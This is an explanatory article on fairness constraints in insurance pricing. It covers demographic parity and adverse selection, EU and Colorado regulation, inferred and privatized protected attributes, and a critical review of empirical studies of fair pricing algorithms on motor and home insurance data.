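Lindholm and colleagues conclude that demographic parity is not a reasonable requirement for insurance prices, though they advise insurers to monitor the gaps between groups. Their main doubt is about data such as night-time driving recorded by a device in the car. Night driving may raise risk, but one racial group may do more of it because of past barriers in employment or housing. The discrimination-free price would include the full charge for night driving, and someone who defends parity by appeal to historical injustice would object to that charge.

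### Who subsidises whom, and who leaves

In the first example, the parity price of €300 is €75 above women's average claims and €75 below men's. With 1,000 customers of each sex, women as a group pay €75,000 a year towards men's claims. The rule equalises prices by making the group with lower claims pay more, which is easier to defend if the group with higher claims is the disadvantaged one.

Now suppose a competitor doesn't pool, and offers €240 only to owners of small cars, whose claims average €225. It can do this without knowing anyone's sex. As small-car owners leave the first insurer, its single price has to rise to cover the claims of those who remain.

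| Small-car owners who stay | Break-even price for everyone who remains |
|---|---|
| All | €300 |
| Half | €325 |
| A quarter | €345 |
| None | €375 |

Each price increase gives the remaining small-car owners another reason to leave. This is adverse selection, in which customers who are cheap to insure leave a pool that charges everyone the same price, leaving the more expensive ones behind. It may happen slowly, because many people don't compare prices.

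Once all the small-car owners have left, each insurer charges all its own customers the same amount, so both satisfy demographic parity exactly. Across the market, however, men pay €341.25 on average and women €273.75, a gap of €67.50. That is almost as large as the €75 gap when a single insurer leaves sex out of its pricing. A constraint on one insurer's model therefore can't produce parity across a market where competitors sort customers differently.

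Countries that want strong risk pooling regulate the insurance market rather than the pricing model. Under community rating, each insurer must charge everyone the same price for the same health plan, whatever their risk. Boonen and colleagues give Australia, Ireland, the Netherlands and Switzerland as examples. They warn that the system can fail without effective risk equalisation, in which insurers with healthier customers compensate those with sicker ones.

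### What the law requires

Community rating goes further than parity, but it applies mainly to health insurance. Lindholm and colleagues wrote in 2024 that regulators did not mandate any form of group fairness for risk-based prices. The main European and American rules described here don't require it either.

The EU's Gender Directive (2004/113/EC) forbids differences in individual premiums and benefits that result from using sex as a factor. It originally let member states make exceptions where actuarial data supported them, but in the Test-Achats case the Court of Justice ruled in March 2011 that this provision would be invalid from 21 December 2012. A model must therefore give the same price to a man and a woman whose other features are the same.

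The ban doesn't require equal averages. The European Commission's guidelines on the ruling allow insurers to keep using factors that correlate with sex if they are true risk factors in their own right, such as engine size. That clearly covers the €100 that a powerful engine adds to expected claims in the table, but it's less clear whether it covers the extra €50 added because the driver is probably male. It's also uncertain how a court would view a model that used sex in training but not afterwards, as both the reduction and the discrimination-free price do.

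The EU's AI Act of 2024 lists AI systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance as high-risk. It does not list those for motor and home insurance. The duties of providers of high-risk systems include examining training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, keeping technical documentation and allowing human oversight. The Act sets no limit on the difference between groups' prices. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027.

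The Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021) prohibits unfair discrimination by race, sex, disability and several other characteristics. It also covers algorithms and outside data such as credit scores. The law treats a disproportionately bad outcome for a group as unfair if it exceeds what the link to losses and costs reasonably supports. This is closer to conditional parity than to demographic parity because it permits gaps that match costs.

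The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) turns part of this into duties for life, motor and health insurers that use such data. They must keep an inventory of their models, document tests for unfair discrimination by race, monitor the models over time and correct any problems the tests find. The board or one of its committees must oversee the work. These duties were extended to motor and health insurers from October 2025, and their first full compliance reports were due on 1 July 2026. The regulation sets no numerical limit on price gaps and leaves the tests to separate rules. The Division's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* (2023) includes tests of life insurance approvals and premium rates. An article by Milliman, an actuarial consultancy, written after the governance rules for life insurers took effect in November 2023, described that testing regulation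 as unfinished.

In May 2026 Colorado replaced its general AI act with a narrower one, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which covers insurance pricing among other decisions. From 1 January 2027, it requires companies to tell people when an automated system materially influences such a decision. If the result is adverse, they must explain the system's role within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer a review by a person who can override the decision. A much worse price counts as adverse if it is likely to limit someone's access to cover. A price drawn at random from a mixture of models would be awkward to explain under this law, though the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the act includes special accommodations for insurers. A lawsuit by the company x.AI could have delayed the start date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI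 Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), but the state's draft rules of October 2026 kept it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least another twelve months.

Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it harms a protected group without sufficient justification. The doctrine applies to employment under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that it applies to housing under the Fair Housing Act. How far it applies to insurance pricing is disputed, partly because states regulate most insurance and partly because insurers can argue that risk justifies the difference. A plaintiff can therefore begin with a difference in average prices between groups, but the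 insurer may defeat the claim with a sound actuarial reason. In April 2025 an executive order told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The order did not repeal the statutes, and private lawsuits remain possible.

None of these laws requires an insurer to adopt demographic parity, and an insurer whose model explicitly uses the protected attribute to achieve it may break one of them.

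### When the insurer doesn't hold the attribute

The reduction and the discrimination-free price both need the protected attribute in the training data. According to Boonen and colleagues, many EU insurers stopped collecting data on sex in response to the ban on using it in pricing. Data on race are scarcer still. Lindholm and colleagues suggest that when an insurer can get the attribute for a representative sample, it should estimate P(a | x) from that sample and use the weighted regression for the discrimination-free price.

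Otherwise, it can infer the attribute. Colorado's draft testing regulation has a section on estimating race and ethnicity. A common method combines surname and address using Bayes' rule. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are Hispanic, and a Hispanic person is one-third as likely as anyone else to live in a certain neighbourhood. Someone with that surname who lives in that neighbourhood then has a 0.6·1/(0.6·1 + 0.4·3), or 33%, probability of being Hispanic.

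Random errors in group labels make the measured price gap smaller than the true one. If the groups are equally large and a random 20% of labels in each group are wrong, a true gap of €75 looks like €45. An insurer that reduced the measured gap to €15 would still have a true gap of €25. Dividing the measured gap by 0.6 corrects for this, but only if the errors are random. Errors in labels inferred from addresses aren't, because the address may also affect the price. The measured gap then mixes differences between races with differences between neighbourhoods, and it can be too large or too small.

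Deliberate noise is easier to handle because we know how it arose. *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2025) uses randomized response, which sometimes randomly replaces a person's true group with another, so nobody who sees the recorded group can be sure it is the true one. A trusted third party holds the recorded groups. The insurer sends it claims and features, possibly transformed, and the third party trains a separate model for each group.

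With two groups and answers that are right 80% of the time, each customer enters the model for their recorded group with weight 0.8/0.6 = 4/3 and the model for the other group with weight −0.2/0.6 = −1/3. Take 100 owners of powerful cars, 75 men who cost €400 each and 25 women who cost €300 each. On average, the noise produces these records:

| Recorded as | Actual men | Actual women | Average claims |
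|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 60 | 5 | €392 |
| Woman | 15 | 20 | €343 |

Without a correction, the difference between men and women appears to be €49 instead of €100. In the men's model, the weighted claims are 4/3·25,500 − 1/3·12,000 = €30,000 and the weighted number of people is 4/3·65 − 1/3·35 = 75, which gives exactly €400 per person. The women's model gives €300 in the same way.

Privacy makes the estimates less precise. In Zhang and colleagues' error bound, one of the sampling terms grows by a factor of 1/(2π − 1), where π is the probability that a customer's group is recorded correctly. Offsetting this factor takes about 2.8 times as much data at π = 0.8 and 25 times as much at π = 0.6. If π is unknown, the third party can estimate it from customers whose other features identify their group with certainty, since the share of correct records among them is π. Such customers may be hard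 to find, and underestimating π does more harm than overestimating it.

The same weights should work for the reduction, because its constraints are also built from group averages. The third party would then have to take part in every round of training, or at least supply the noisy labels. The already large sampling error for small groups would also grow.

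## Tests on insurance data

In *Measuring and Mitigating Biases in Motor Insurance Pricing*, Moriah, Vermet and Charpentier (2023) tested the exponentiated-gradient reduction on an insurer's confidential data about policies covering broken car windows. Men were the main drivers on 58.4% of the contracts, and 2.7% of the contracts had a claim. The average claim cost €580 and the largest €1,825. All the customers had the same mileage package, which should remove some of the difference in how far men and women drive.

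The reference model was a generalized linear model, the standard kind of regression in insurance, and did not use sex as a predictor. Random forests and boosted trees were slightly more accurate, but not enough to justify the extra work of running them. The model predicted the pure premium directly, so there was no second stage where parity could be lost.

Leaving sex out of the model only slightly weakened the link between sex and price, because combinations of other features predicted sex. For example, 82% of the people who lived in one risk zone and owned a car worth more than €30,000 were men. Moriah and colleagues also tried including sex and then averaging the predictions for men and women, much like the discrimination-free price, but the dependence on sex stayed about the same.

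### Measuring dependence with HGR

The main measure of dependence was HGR, named after Hirschfeld, Gebelein and Rényi. It is the highest possible correlation between any function of the premium and any function of the protected attribute. It is 0 only if the two are independent, and it can't exceed 1.

Suppose again that everyone in group 1 pays €276, and that half of group 2 pays €126 and the other half €426. The ordinary correlation between group and price is 0, because both groups pay €276 on average. But if we replace €276 with 1 and the other two prices with 0, the new variable identifies the group perfectly, so HGR is 1.

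With two groups, the squared HGR is the share of the variance in group membership that the premium explains, whether or not the relationship is linear. The reference model's HGR was 28.97%, so its premiums explained about 8.4% of the variance in sex.

Nobody can compute HGR exactly from a sample, because there are infinitely many transformations to try. Moriah and colleagues used an estimate based on smoothed distributions, which seems to be too high, at least for the raw claims. The 97.3% of contracts without a claim provide almost no information about sex, so even if every claimant were a woman, the HGR between claims and sex could be only about 0.20, but the paper gives 0.31. The estimate may work better for predicted premiums, which aren't mostly zero. Still, a difference of two or three percentage points between methods is weak evidence, especially as the paper gives no confidence intervals.

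### The reduction compared with four other methods

For the reduction, Moriah and colleagues used bounded group loss, which limits the average error in each group to ζ. They started with ζ = 0.00001 and multiplied it by ten until the procedure converged, at ζ = 0.1. For smaller limits, they tried grid searches with 3,000 points and capped individual errors, but the results were worse.

The table compares the reduction with the other methods tested. Errors are root mean squared errors in euros, and the last column gives total claims divided by total premiums.

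| Method | HGR | Error | Claims / premiums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model without sex | 28.97% | 164.21 | 99.71% |
| Deleting variables correlated with sex | 18.25% | 170.61 | 99.30% |
| Subtracting the part of each feature that sex predicts | 27.66% | 163.03 | 99.79% |
| Adding synthetic customers | 28.05% | 164.88 | 99.69% |
| Reduction with bounded group loss | 31.74% | 164.30 | 99.70% |
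| Moving prices towards those of similar customers | 29.05% | 164.72 | 99.39% |

The reduction had the highest dependence on sex of all, although its error hardly changed.

Only deleting variables lowered the dependence on sex by much. The chosen version dropped four: the presence of a second driver, the type of gearbox, the type of fuel and the price of the car. The error rose by 3.9%, or about 2,140 squared euros, which is surprisingly large. Charging everyone the same price would remove all dependence on sex and raise the error only by the variance of the original premiums. That variance would reach 2,140 only if the premiums had a standard deviation of €46, but the average premium on the test data was only about €30 a year. A flat price might therefore have been more accurate than the model with four variables deleted, unless something else differed between the two calculations.

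Subtracting the part of each feature that sex predicts gave the lowest error. But this result was selected from 100 settings, and the dependence on sex varied among them without any pattern, so the small improvement may be due to chance. Adding 9,588 synthetic customers evened out the numbers of men and women at each level of claims but did not address the links between sex and the other features.

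The last method compares each customer with the five most similar customers of the other sex and moves their prices closer together. It reduced the price gaps between these customers but did not change HGR, since men and women can still have different cars and live in different places. Applying the method more strongly moved all prices towards a single price.

### Why the error limit didn't help

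Moriah and colleagues give the main reason themselves, which is that similar errors for men and women don't make the prices independent of sex.

The method used to search for ζ probably made things worse. Most of the error in insurance predictions comes from chance. If 2.7% of customers each claim €580 and the rest claim nothing, an insurer that knows these odds exactly still has a root mean squared error of €94. No choice of model or multipliers can bring a group's error below this kind of noise.

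A useful limit ζ lies between the lowest error the worse-off group can have and the error it already has under the ordinary model. That range must be narrow here, because the mean squared error differs by less than 10% between the best and worst methods in the table. Each step in the search multiplied ζ by ten, so the search could easily have jumped from limits that no model can meet to one that the ordinary model already met.

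The paper doesn't state the scale of the loss. If we divide all amounts by the largest claim, the reference model's mean squared error is about 0.008. If the two groups' errors are similar, a limit of 0.001 can't realistically be met, and a limit of 0.01 has no effect.

If the limit of 0.1 was already met, the multipliers should have settled near zero and the result should have been close to ordinary training. The rise in HGR would then need another explanation, such as noise in the estimate or a difference in how the base learner fits the data. In either case, the trial provides little evidence about how well the reduction can enforce parity on premiums.

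### What a trial of the parity algorithm would need

Moriah and colleagues chose bounded group loss because they thought enforcing demographic parity or equalized odds on continuous predictions "remains an unresolved challenge" for this method. This was already out of date for demographic parity, because Agarwal and colleagues had published an algorithm for it in 2019, with proofs and experiments. The statement is more accurate for equalized odds, which the 2019 paper doesn't cover, and it does describe what Fairlearn offers. An insurer would still have to deal with four things before running the 2019 algorithm on claims data.

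The theorem requires outcomes bounded between 0 and 1, but claims per year of cover can be very large. The shortest contract in the glass data lasted 0.34% of a year, or about 30 hours. A €580 claim on a contract that short comes to more than €170,000 a year, and a cap of €1,825 would remove nearly all of that amount.

The fast least-squares training method also has a problem, because its targets depend only on the rounded outcome and the group. Since 97.3% of outcomes are zero, almost all the women would share one target and almost all the men another. The method could then move the groups' averages but could do little to change the shapes of their distributions.

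With squared loss, both problems have the same remedy. The cost of crossing a threshold z is z − y, which is linear in the outcome y, so the average cost stays the same if we replace each customer's actual claims with their expected claims. The insurer can therefore fit an ordinary premium model first and use its predictions as the outcomes, which then lie in a modest range and differ from customer to customer. But any error in the first model carries over, and the theorem then compares the fair prices with that model's predictions instead of with real claims.

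**Exposure weights.** Contracts differ in how long they were in force, and this can change who seems to pay more. The trial's 14,000 test contracts give these figures for the reference model:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 6,069 | 7,931 |
| Years of cover | 4,776.6 | 7,114.6 |
| Total predicted premiums | €154,953 | €206,931 |
| Premium per contract | €25.53 | €26.09 |
| Premium per year of cover | €32.44 | €29.09 |

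Men pay slightly more per contract, but women pay 12% more per year of cover, because men's contracts lasted longer on average. Both comparisons conflict with another figure in the paper, which puts men's average premium under this model 27% above women's. A trial should weight each contract by its time in force, both in the loss and in the share of each group above a threshold. The weights don't depend on the model, so the constraints stay linear.

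**Choosing a fine enough grid in euros.** The 2019 experiments used 40 evenly spaced thresholds. Suppose all women pay €20 and all men €40. The table shows what happens to these prices on three grids. The row counts assume about 60,000 training contracts, as in the glass data.

| Range of the grid | Thresholds | Width of a cell | €20 and €40 round down to | Average gap that a slack of 0.01 allows | Rows for the classification version |
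|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0 to €1,825 | 40 | €45.63 | €0 and €0 | €18.25 | 2.4 million |
| €0 to €1,825 | 913 | €2 | About €20 and €40 | €18.25 | 55 million |
| €0 to €120 | 40 | €3 | €18 and €39 | €1.20 | 2.4 million |

On the first grid the algorithm finds perfect parity, although men pay twice as much as women. The second grid detects the difference, but it needs 23 times as many rows and its slack is just as loose in euros. The third grid is the best of the three if almost nobody's premium is above €120, because it doesn't distinguish between premiums above that amount.

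The thresholds can be unevenly spaced, because the costs of the crossings still add up to the loss as long as each cost reflects the width of its step. An insurer could cover the whole range with about 85 thresholds by putting them every €2 up to €100 and every €50 above that.

The parity constraints don't require total premiums to match total claims, so the prices can add up to too little. The average price is the sum, over all thresholds, of the cell width times the share of customers priced at or above the threshold, plus a constant for rounding. This is linear in the shares that the algorithm already measures, so the insurer can add the requirement as two more inequalities, each with its own multiplier. It is simpler to multiply every price by the same factor after training. This preserves demographic parity, but the prices may be slightly less accurate than if the algorithm had accounted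 for the total during training.

The insurer would also have to replace the random draws, for example by hashing, and then check parity again. This check is easy because parity depends on the predicted prices and not on the claims, which are noisy. With 6,069 women and 7,931 men in the test set, the measured share of either group above a given price is accurate to within about 1.3 percentage points.

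### Parity in other pricing models

Other researchers have tested fair insurance prices without the reduction. Boonen and colleagues used 100,000 motor liability policies to predict property damage costs. They took their parity ratio from Xin and Huang, who in 2024 linked insurance regulations to fairness criteria and to pricing models such as XGBoost, focusing mainly on group parity. The table shows the results with boosted trees.

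| Pricing method | Error | Women's average / men's |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model with sex | 459.10 | 0.743 |
| Ordinary model without sex | 462.37 | 0.892 |
| Discrimination-free price | 461.30 | 0.885 |
| Optimal transport | 461.32 | 0.889 |
| Subtracting the part of each feature that sex predicts | 465.78 | 0.946 |
| Adjusting the claims themselves | 462.90 | 0.886 |
| Combination of the last two | 462.71 | 0.936 |

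Subtracting the part of the features that sex predicts came closest to giving men and women equal averages. Compared with leaving out sex, it halved the remaining gap and raised the error by 0.7%. The same method had barely worked on the glass data, where only the numerical features were adjusted and the strongest correlation with sex was 8%.

The result for optimal transport is strange, because the method gives both groups the same distribution of prices by construction, so the ratio should be close to 1. Boonen and colleagues attribute the result to the model's continued use of proxies, but that can't be the reason, because matching the distributions works whatever caused them to differ. A more likely explanation is that their general set-up predicts the frequency and severity of claims separately, and parity may have been lost when they multiplied the two.

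On this data set, most of the fair prices were higher for young women, and lower for young men, than the model that included sex predicted. On a second data set of 17,001 policies, only the method that adjusts the features clearly had this effect. The other methods mostly made younger drivers subsidise older drivers of the same sex.

The test for adverse selection compared the fair prices with those of the model that leaves out sex, then examined the actual claims of customers whose fair price was lower. These customers tended to be cheap to insure when the prices came from generalized linear models but expensive when they came from boosted trees, even though boosted trees predicted claims more accurately.

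Regression trees can also achieve parity. *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (2026) cites two methods that use them, DPTree and DPForest. A tree sorts customers into classes, and the insurer charges each class its average claims. The price is independent of sex if every class has the same proportion of women as the whole portfolio, so the method allows only splits that keep this balance. In a portfolio with 40% women, for example, it couldn't put owners of powerful cars in a separate class if only 25% of them were women. The insurer can price a new customer without random draws or knowing the customer's sex, but the classes stay balanced only while the mix of customers stays the same.

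### Parity in the commercial price

In *OptiGrad*, Grari and Detyniecki (2024), who both work at the insurer AXA, aimed for parity in the final price, after the insurer has added its margin. They used 46,129 car insurance records, partly synthetic. Their model multiplies each customer's pure premium by a factor between 1.2 and 1.6, chosen to earn a high margin while enough customers still accept the offer. A penalty on HGR discourages any dependence between the final price and the protected attribute.

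Without the penalty, the dependence of the price on age varied with the share of customers the insurer wanted to win and was strongest at the lowest and highest shares, about 23% and 27%. This is evidence that commercial adjustments can bring back a disparity even if the insurer leaves age out of the model.

With the strongest penalty, HGR on the test data fell from 0.16 to 0.09 for age and from 0.13 to 0.07 for employment status. The larger falls that the paper highlights, to 0.07 and 0.06, are from the training data. The trade-off between margin and sales stayed about the same except at the strongest penalty. Grari and Detyniecki use a fixed penalty weight and gradient descent, so the pricing and sales models must be differentiable, but the method gives each customer one fixed price.

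### Equal errors in home insurance

*Customer Profitability Forecasting using Fair Boosting* (St-Jean, 2021), a master's thesis on Canadian home insurance, cites both fairness rules from the 2019 reduction paper but uses neither of its algorithms. Instead, it changes the loss of boosted trees so that groups whose average error exceeds a moving threshold get more weight in the next round of training. As with bounded group loss, the goal is similar accuracy for every group, not similar prices, and the model may use age and sex as rating factors.

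The training data had 1.9 million rows from 2012 to 2016, and the test data came from 2017. St-Jean formed 12 groups from sex and six age bands, and averaged the worst 10% of errors in each group. The target was for the highest average to be at most 1.2 times the lowest, but the constraint reduced the ratio only from 1.92 to 1.85.

The group with the largest errors, men aged 65 and over, improved by 2%. Ten of the twelve groups got worse, including the one with the smallest errors, and the rise in that group's errors helped bring the ratio down. Some of the averages are also unreliable. The test data included only 176 women under 25, so the worst 10% of their errors came from about 18 rows.

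Adding the constraint raised the ratio of total claims to total predicted premiums from 97% to 109%, so an insurer using the constrained model would have lost money before expenses. A requirement that premiums cover claims, like the one suggested above for the parity algorithm, would guard against this on the training data, though claims in a later year could still exceed premiums.

### Studies from 2026

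The 2026 studies of insurance data described here don't test the parity algorithm either. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) uses 18,276 Belgian motor liability records, 28% of them from women, to learn decision rules that are fair to both sexes in the decisions themselves and in their outcomes. It classifies drivers as high or low risk by their record on the no-claims scale and bases the premium on that classification.

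Huang and Hooker audited existing prices instead of correcting them. All 34 insurers in their Illinois study failed a test of conditional parity. The test for proxy discrimination flagged none of them under the standard formula, but showed a statistically significant effect at all 34 under a corrected one. At 16 insurers, the effect also met the study's own threshold for size.
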